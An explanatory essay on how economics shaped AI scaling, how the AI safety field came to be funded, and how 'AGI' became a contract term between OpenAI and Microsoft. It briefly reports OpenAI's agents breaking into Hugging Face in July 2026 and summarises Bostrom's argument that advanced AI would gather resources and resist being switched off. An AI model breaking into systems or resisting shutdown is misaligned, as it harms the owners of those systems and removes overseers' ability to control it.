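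IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* uses Donald MacKenzie's description of economics as "an engine, not a camera" to suggest that the forecast helped drive the progress it predicted, while allowing that materials limit how fast anyone can shrink a circuit. Chip firms expected processors to keep getting faster as well as denser. The density forecast kept coming true, but clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s because smaller transistors no longer used proportionately less power, and chips overheated. Firms had planned for both improvements, so planning cannot explain why only the density forecast held.

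Unlike Moore's forecast, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes no dates. It predicts how a hundredfold increase in computing would change the loss, but companies decide whether and when to pay for that increase. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate that yields a hundredfold increase in just under four years. Making a model larger is easier to schedule than inventing a new technique, which suits a company that has to justify its spending every quarter.

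### The hardware lottery

Planning of this kind favours methods that suit the chips a company can buy. Hooker wrote *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) while she was at Google. The title refers to cases in which an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Training one consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An ordinary processor handles instructions more or less one after another and spends much of its time moving numbers to and from memory. A graphics chip does thousands of simple multiplications at once, because drawing a video game scene requires it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two such cores and four graphics chips. Hooker calls it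 a fluke that a chip made for gamers suited neural networks so well.

She argues that this fit, or its absence, largely explains why neural networks took so long to be accepted. This explanation works better for the years after 1986 than for the 1960s, when researchers had no effective way to train several layers. Good hardware also seems to be necessary for a method to succeed, but not sufficient. Symbolic AI lost ground even though it had programming languages designed for it in the 1980s and, as Hooker notes, engineers built most of the decade's specialised machines, including Japan's Fifth Generation computers, to run logic programs.

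The lottery is also becoming less random. A new chip costs $30–80 million, takes two or three years to develop, and pays for itself only if customers want it for more than three years, so designers build for methods that are already popular. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for mainstream networks, which puts researchers who want to test them on a large scale at a disadvantage. Shared chips reinforce the epistemic monoculture that shared benchmarks encouraged.

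### From universities to companies

Universities cannot buy chips by the thousand. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described the consequences in *Science* in 2023. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, lists computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers as the three ingredients that companies had come to dominate.

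About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did by 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when the average industry model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Companies, alone or with universities, held the top score on leading benchmarks 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 onward.

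Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI counts, companies produced 87 and universities one, while most of the rest were collaborations. The list is one research group's selection, but the gap is too wide to depend on a few borderline cases. The movement of researchers into companies, however, has partly reversed. In Stanford HAI's figures for the United States and Canada, industry hired 280 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 288 in 2024, when its share was 63%, while the number who stayed in academia rose from 79 to 145. If universities are regaining researchers but not producing notable models, the main obstacle is probably computing power.

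The scaling relationship helps explain this shift, since it gives an advantage to whoever can afford the most computing. But governments could have paid for large AI models, as they did for particle accelerators that no university could afford. They made a political choice to spend far less than companies did. In 2021, American agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion.

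As a result, outsiders can no longer check the scaling relationship on the models that matter most. Besiroglu and colleagues had a graph to measure, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing the number of parameters and the amount of training data for their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

### Borrowing against the forecast

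For years the largest technology companies paid for AI mostly out of profits from other businesses, but in 2026 they borrowed heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that AI-related bonds from the biggest cloud companies would more than double that year, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. The industry as a whole, including chipmakers and data-centre operators, was borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, such as the UK.

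These companies have financial commitments beyond bonds. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, puts their total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees. This exposure is not a loss, and some of the guarantees may never cost anything. But a company that leases a data centre must pay for it even if its next model is poor. Such contracts commit companies to spending based on what they expect from AI, and some investment agreements mention AGI by name.

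These commitments make companies more likely to go ahead with the next round of scaling. A company that has leased a building and ordered chips saves little by leaving them idle, and its suppliers have borrowed money on the basis of its orders. The Bank worries that trouble in one part of this network would spread to the rest.

Investors can still change their minds. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The Hong Kong Economic Journal, summarising the Bank's report, attributes the sharp falls in share prices to worries about the prospects of AI companies. The Bank still thought prices were high by some measures and depended on technology companies earning the profits investors expected from AI. Meeting that expectation takes $305 billion of outside money in a year, so it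 can fail simply because lenders stop believing in it.

### Proofs that money could not fake

In many respects, scaling looks like a self-fulfilling expectation. The forecast that scaling would improve models spread in 2020, investment followed, and then models got better. Investors' belief alone could explain why companies built large models and why those models topped the benchmarks that companies chose to advertise, but not how a model could correctly prove a theorem that people had failed to prove for decades.

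On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains the problem. It concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. On a 20-by-20 grid, each is a sum of about 2.4 quintillion terms. The determinant has a shortcut that takes roughly n³ steps for an n-by-n grid, or about 8,000 here. The theorem rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent using additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least

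exp(c(ln n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. A polynomial shortcut would take about n^k steps for some fixed k, and n^k is the same as exp(k ln n). However large k is, (ln n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k ln n, so the polynomial falls short.

Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by the same rules, whoever paid for the proof. Three days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a still more famous result, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That proof also has a Lean version, which runs to 17.4 million lines according to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

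On 24 November OpenAI proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4, contrary to what many experts expected. Multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps with the fastest possible method and about n^3 with the usual one. Researchers had been trying to find ω since the 1960s. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident that it was 2. Their confidence had influenced which questions people worked on. With ω at 9/4, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8 rather than 4.

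The proofs also appeared in the same month that AI shares fell. This counts against the idea that investors' belief in AI makes it more capable, although the companies had paid for their models before the shares fell.

Money explains why two companies produced these results instead of mathematics departments, and why they came in 2026 rather than, say, 2036. It has also changed how academics work. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about finding the cheapest way to connect points in a network, and wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas. Money probably also influenced the choice of subject. A computer can immediately check whether a proof is right, so companies can train models on mathematics with far less human help than they would need for history or diplomacy. The proofs are much weaker evidence that the same spending would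 buy as much progress in subjects where a computer can't check answers this way.

### Whether another method would have done as well

Scaling the mainstream method was enough to produce the 2026 results, but it may not have been the only way or the cheapest. As far as Aaronson could tell, Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs of VP ≠ VNP used similar techniques. This may be because the mathematics allows few other approaches, or because the two companies train such similar models that the models tend to find the same arguments.

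A standard language model writes text one token after another, whereas a diffusion language model starts with noise or blanks and improves the whole passage over several rounds. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the best number of parameters and the best amount of data grow with the computing budget at nearly the same rates for both kinds. For a given budget, however, the diffusion models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for standard ones. Smooth scaling is therefore not unique to the method that companies chose, but diffusion looks like a worse option if text is running out. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that diffusion models also lack efficient hardware, because chip designers have concentrated on standard models.

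Scale may matter less than companies assumed. OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo performs comparably on several benchmarks and attributes this to its developers' careful selection of training data. That does not prove that the large models were unnecessary, since developers often train small models on text that larger ones have written, and similar scores on several benchmarks do not establish similar ability on much harder problems.

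Scaling formulas are a fairly cheap way to look for better methods. Researchers can train small versions of a neglected design, fit the curve and see whether its loss falls faster than the mainstream design's. A steeper curve would be a good reason to pay for a larger test. A disappointing curve would be less conclusive, because Kaplan's group drew the wrong conclusion from small models, and because a method that runs badly on today's chips gets less training for the same money. Only a full-sized attempt would settle the question, and nobody has yet given a rival method anything like the computing power that the mainstream one gets.

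## How AI safety became a funded field

People who feared advanced AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that have taken scaling furthest. These founders came out of a movement, now usually called AI safety, that tries to prevent powerful AI systems from causing disasters, including human extinction. The fear is about as old as the computer, but for the first fifty years hardly anyone worked on the problem for a living. A single donor now expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026.

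### An argument without a budget

Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who studied feedback and control, gave a more specific reason for concern. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to beat him at draughts. Wiener concluded that machines can "transcend some of the limitations of their designers" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*), so people who build a machine may not be able to control it. Machines may also act too fast for anyone to step in. Wiener therefore wanted designers to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really wanted. Samuel replied that a machine has no will of its own and does only what people have told it to do.

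In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. This possibility remains a central worry about AI. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

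The argument depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2. If each instead takes 20% longer than the last, ten redesigns take 26 years and there is no intelligence explosion. Neither Good nor anyone else in 1965 had evidence about which was more realistic.

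Wiener and the others who raised early alarms about AI reasoned from what a machine might do in principle. About the best evidence Wiener had was a program that played decent draughts, so the linear account, in which alarm follows demonstrated ability, doesn't explain their concern. Money doesn't explain it either, since nobody was paying them to worry. For decades, few people acted on their conclusions.

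### Forums, institutes and a book

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old writer, helped found the Singularity Institute to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that such an AI would be dangerous unless its designers first worked out how to give it the right goals, and the institute changed its purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 to study existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. From 2009 much of the discussion of these ideas took place on Yudkowsky's website, LessWrong.

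Most of the money came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. It first focused on global poverty, but some members applied the same reasoning to human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. It saves far more if future generations count, as they do in longtermism, a branch of the movement. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure how much a grant has lowered the chance of extinction, if at all.

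Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. A machine can be very intelligent and have almost any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought leading AI researchers to Puerto Rico to meet people from the movement. Elon Musk gave $10 million soon afterwards, and by July the institute had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. The sums were small even then, but the grants gave academics a respectable reason to work on a subject many of their colleagues found embarrassing.

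Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, entered the field in the same year. It mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (Berger and Oehlsen) reports that few other philanthropists were interested. In 2016 the organisation estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within 20 years. Alexander Berger, now its chief executive, summed up the reasoning in an interview as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

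### Companies founded on the danger

Some of the first people to fund work on the risks of AI also invested in its development. Peter Thiel, then a major backer of the Singularity Institute, invested in DeepMind soon after its founding in 2010. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whose fears about AI led him to help set up the Future of Life Institute, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

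In February 2015 Sam Altman, a start-up investor, wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he told Musk, in an email later released in a lawsuit, that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In December they and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces Altman's decision to start OpenAI to the movement's "doomer" canon. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

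In 2021 the Amodeis and five former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic. They reasoned that if powerful AI was coming anyway, people who worried about it should be among the leading developers. Tallinn led the first investment, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Jared Kaplan, another founder, had led the group that measured the scaling relationship at OpenAI. He and Dario Amodei first bonded as doctoral students, discussing which charities do the most good while sharing a car, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

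Safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Dario Amodei among them, published a way to teach a machine a goal that nobody can write down precisely, which is close to the problem Wiener had raised. A person watches pairs of short clips of the machine's behaviour and picks the better one. The researchers then fit a model that gives every clip a score r, so that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

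P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

When a person compares two clips, they should prefer one that scores two points higher about 88% of the time. Researchers then train the machine to earn high scores. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had used reinforcement learning from human feedback on its language models. People preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A model that does what people ask is safer in one sense and also a much better product. That November the company released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way, and the investment boom followed.

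It is hard to say how much the movement sped up AI. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had published smooth curves relating error to data and model size in 2017, and Google had invented the transformer and built unreleased chatbots, so large language models would have come without OpenAI, probably within a few years. But Google was in no hurry to release its chatbots until ChatGPT gave it a competitor. Altman's belief that somebody would build advanced AI anyway was partly self-fulfilling, because by acting on it he gave Google a rival, though he could fairly answer that the belief was also true.

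### One epistemic community

In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang argue that overlapping groups of effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values, methods and standards of evidence. They use the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's idea of an "epistemic culture", the practices by which a group of experts settles what it knows, and analyse four areas of the community's activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their view, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in these areas. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, take a job at an AI company on advice from the forums, and keep reading safety research on the forums in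 the evenings.

Forecasting connects the community's beliefs to how it spends its money. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and later led a team that investigated the beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes. He recalls in Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, that one summary of the team's hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

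The movement's researchers also built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that they escaped academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths.

The prizes fit Ahmed and colleagues' description of an echo chamber less well, because they were open to work that challenged the donors' own views. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a new donor, offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI (Beckstead, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*). One assumption was a 15% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, would lead to catastrophe through loss of control. The fund offered its top prize for an argument that moved this figure below 3% or above 75%. Open Philanthropy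 also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that, by Berger and Oehlsen's account, strongly challenged its thinking, though in both contests the donor still chose the question.

Ahmed and colleagues described one community in detail and did not compare it with others. Particle physicists also recruit students, share methods and decide among themselves what counts as evidence, but they can test their predictions by experiment. Open Philanthropy's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 cannot be proved wrong on its own, because it also implies a 90% chance that no such AI will exist by then. Only a long series of such forecasts would show whether the community's methods work.

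### What the donors gave

By early 2025 the donor had made more than 310 grants worth over $450 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. The yearly figures have since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building:

| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
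| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion |

In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new research organisation called Resolution. Most of its money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. In 2025 it gave over $1 billion to all its causes, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors, according to Berger's annual letter.

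Berger and Oehlsen put companies' capital spending on AI data centres in 2024 at more than $200 billion, about 1,200 times what Open Philanthropy committed to AI safety that year. The ratio leaves out safety funding from other donors and governments, as well as the companies' own safety research. Data centres are also used much of the time to serve customers. Even so, no plausible correction would bring the two sums close.

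The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed the risk of the field relying on one fortune. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, launched the Future Fund in early 2022, and by September it had committed about $160 million across its causes. In November FTX went bankrupt, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a warning to the prize announcement that payment now seemed very unlikely, and suggested that entrants try a contest at Open Philanthropy. FTX had also invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's administrators later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers.

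The collapse of FTX came close to an experiment on whether the movement's money kept people worried about AI. If it did, the worry should have faded in 2023, but it grew. The test was imperfect, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy and Open Philanthropy kept funding the field. The most likely explanation is that seeing what AI could do mattered more than losing a donor, much as the linear account would predict.

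Coefficient Giving's reasons for its recent growth are more mixed. It cites rapid progress in AI, but it also expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to be ready for their money, a reason unrelated to the size of the danger.

### The split between safety and ethics

Researchers in a neighbouring field, AI ethics, study harms that AI systems already do, such as misidentifying Black people, and ask who should be held responsible. They draw partly on STS. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested whether the AI safety and AI ethics fields work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics.

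Their measure of separation is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same field:

H = (links within safety + links within ethics) / all links

Overall, 83.1% of co-author links were between researchers in the same field. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. The overall figure is higher because a link between the fields counts once in the total but counts against each field separately. Out of 1,000 links, the percentages imply about 469 within safety, 362 within ethics and 169 between them. If these people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about 506 links would have been within a field, rather than 831, so they did work disproportionately with people in their own field.

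The gap between the two fields may be narrower than it looks. The three percentages are consistent only if every link belongs to one of those three kinds. Yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, or 51%, had used keywords from both fields. The calculation must either leave these people out or assign each of them to one field, and they are the ones most likely to connect the two. Specialists in most subjects also write mainly with one another, even when they have no quarrel with other specialists.

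Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" that speculation about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers, in turn, complain that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI could count as AI safety, but that people in the field tend to use the term more narrowly.

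The distraction argument seems stronger for attention than for money. Without AI safety, Moskovitz and Tuna would probably have given more to global health or farm animals, their other main causes, rather than to research on biased software. Still, the evidence for a danger clearly did not determine its funding. Researchers had documented bias in face recognition while loss of control was still hypothetical. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who says Google fired her in 2020 over a paper on the harms of language models, started a research institute, DAIR, with $3.7 million from several foundations. Redwood Research, a safety group, received a single $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to Smith. Donors who multiply a small probability by billions of lives will make choices like this even if they agree with Gebru about the evidence.

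### The critics and the replies

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a set of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those ideologies to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability, and they urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI.

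"The TESCREAL Bundle" traces the pursuit of AGI to ideologies rooted in eugenics and recommends building systems with a narrow, defined purpose instead. An idea's origins don't make it false, and the bundle includes both people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to ban it. The recommendation is stronger than the historical argument and doesn't depend on it. Engineers can list the ways a program that reads X-rays might fail, but they can't do that for a system meant to do everything.

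The same scrutiny applies to the critics, who have their own institutions. Gebru and Torres published in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed and colleagues. The issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue in *Introduction for the special issue of “Ideologies of AI”* that a small group of rich industrialists appears to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science.

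In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. This complaint is almost the opposite of Gebru and Torres's, since theirs implies that talk of safety helps the companies, while Williams's implies that closeness to the companies should make the movement less willing to oppose them. Financial interests can therefore push people to raise alarm, which attracts grants, or to play down the risks, which supports a share price.

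Defenders of the movement reply that the concern came before the money, and the dates support them. But the dates don't show that the field would have reached its present size, or chosen the same priorities, without one couple's fortune. Berger told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

They also reply that somebody has to build every field. ARPA built American symbolic AI, and nobody thinks that makes its results false. But ARPA's preferences also left neural networks short of money, so it matters what a dominant donor declines to fund. Berger and Oehlsen say they support people who disagree with them, and they cite two groups they funded. One found that language models could help novices develop pathogens, and the other found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Those groups do disagree about evidence, but a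 harder test would be whether the same donor also pays people to argue that Anthropic should stop.

### What Anthropic's filing changed

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and trading began on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AsiaOne reports that the seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, which implies that they own about $140 billion, or roughly 9% of the company. Anthropic also matches shares that employees give away, and it has promised at least 5% of its stock, worth about $75 billion, to a public-benefit fund. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) reports that the company made this pledge amid increasingly negative public reactions to AI.

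These promises link many of the causes that effective altruists favour to one company's share price. A 10% fall would reduce the value of the founders' pledge by $11 billion, about ten times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their own stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes a personal financial motive, but a charity that plans to spend the money on malaria nets still benefits when the share price rises.

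Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. One example is Redwood, which helped investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That investigation is weak evidence for Berger's claim that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", because OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival. Selling the shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere would be stronger evidence, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money may also go to causes other than AI, or never leave the donors' accounts.

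Anthropic has tried to protect its purpose from its shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

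Readers disagree even about how frightening the filing is. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, finds "apocalyptic warnings" in it. Both readings have some support in the text, because lawyers want a prospectus to list every risk and bankers want it to sell shares.

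*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases, and Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either sum is far larger than the founders' pledge. Mowshowitz describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In 1965, Good warned about this process of AI building better AI.

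## AGI as a research goal and a contract term

The machine that Good described in 1965 had many names before "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) replaced most of them. In about twenty years, AGI went from a fringe label in AI research to OpenAI's mission, and then to a term in contracts worth billions of dollars. Researchers could recruit colleagues and raise money for AGI without agreeing on what it was, but OpenAI and Microsoft eventually needed a definition because they had tied their contract to its arrival.

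### From a fringe label to a company mission

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Most AI programs of the time did one job, such as playing chess, and Goertzel wanted a name for the older ambition of building a machine that could handle any kind of problem. Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security, but Goertzel's circle did not know this, according to Frontier Voices, an online archive of statements by AI leaders.

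OpenAI did the most to make the term respectable. Its April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and makes it the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. In its answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that this had been its one mission since December 2015, but its founding announcement referred instead to advancing "digital intelligence".

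The charter's test for AGI is economic, whereas Legg and Goertzel were interested in how one system handles many kinds of problem. A thousand separate programs, each better than people at one job, could satisfy the charter's wording without any of them being general.

### What the clause did

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI did not want to become a product company, so it proposed to cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows this wording and later versions through OpenAI's website. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the licences were meant "to fund our efforts to build AGI". The arrangement let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without selling it AGI, the technology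 OpenAI existed to build.

The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. It took its definition of AGI almost word for word from the charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a news item from The Verge. The definition includes no test for AGI, so it mattered who decided whether OpenAI had reached it. OpenAI stated on its website in 2023 that its board would decide, and that Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

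The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. By 2025 Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and built products such as Copilot on its models. The clause had become a threat to Microsoft largely because the models had improved, which counts in favour of the linear account.

In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to add a financial threshold to their definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors, about $100 billion in total. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, and the details come from documents described by The Information in December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the threshold as an addition to the older definition, not a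 replacement, and notes that OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

A threshold that high protected Microsoft, but less than it seems to. The reported wording concerns the ability to earn the money, so OpenAI would not have had to earn it before declaring that it had achieved AGI. The declaration would have rested on a profit forecast, which the companies could have disputed indefinitely.

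By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were arguing about AGI itself. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft wanted the contract's AGI clause removed. Both men may have been sincere, but each held the view that suited his company's side of the contract, so their opinions are weak evidence about the technology.

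OpenAI (2025) announced a compromise on 28 October. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft would still have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue after verification, along with its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access was due to end by 2030 anyway. Microsoft's exclusive rights also lasted only until AGI. But Microsoft now held about 27% of OpenAI, so if every dollar OpenAI stopped paying it added a dollar to OpenAI's value, Microsoft would have recovered about 27 cents of that dollar through its shares.

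The panel apparently never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, subject to a cap, would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder also reports that it is gone.

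This was an unusual form of closure, because nobody decided whether OpenAI had built AGI or was about to. The companies ended the dispute by making their payments no longer depend on the answer. The air tyre won acceptance in a similar way, when cyclists stopped judging it as a cure for vibration.

### One system, four definitions

Whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. It doesn't meet the one in OpenAI's charter if nursing, building and cooking count as economically valuable work, as they surely do. Fortune (2025) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as covering only cognitive tasks, which would make it arguable that the model qualifies. For example, the model supplied the main ideas for Khanna, Putterman and Song's network result, but the three researchers were working with it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing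 centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies in such research, which counts against calling the systems "highly autonomous".

The profit test is inconclusive because it depends on an estimate of what GPT-6.2 Astra could earn over its lifetime. OpenAI would have to show that the model could make a profit of about $100 billion, even though competitors may overtake it within months.

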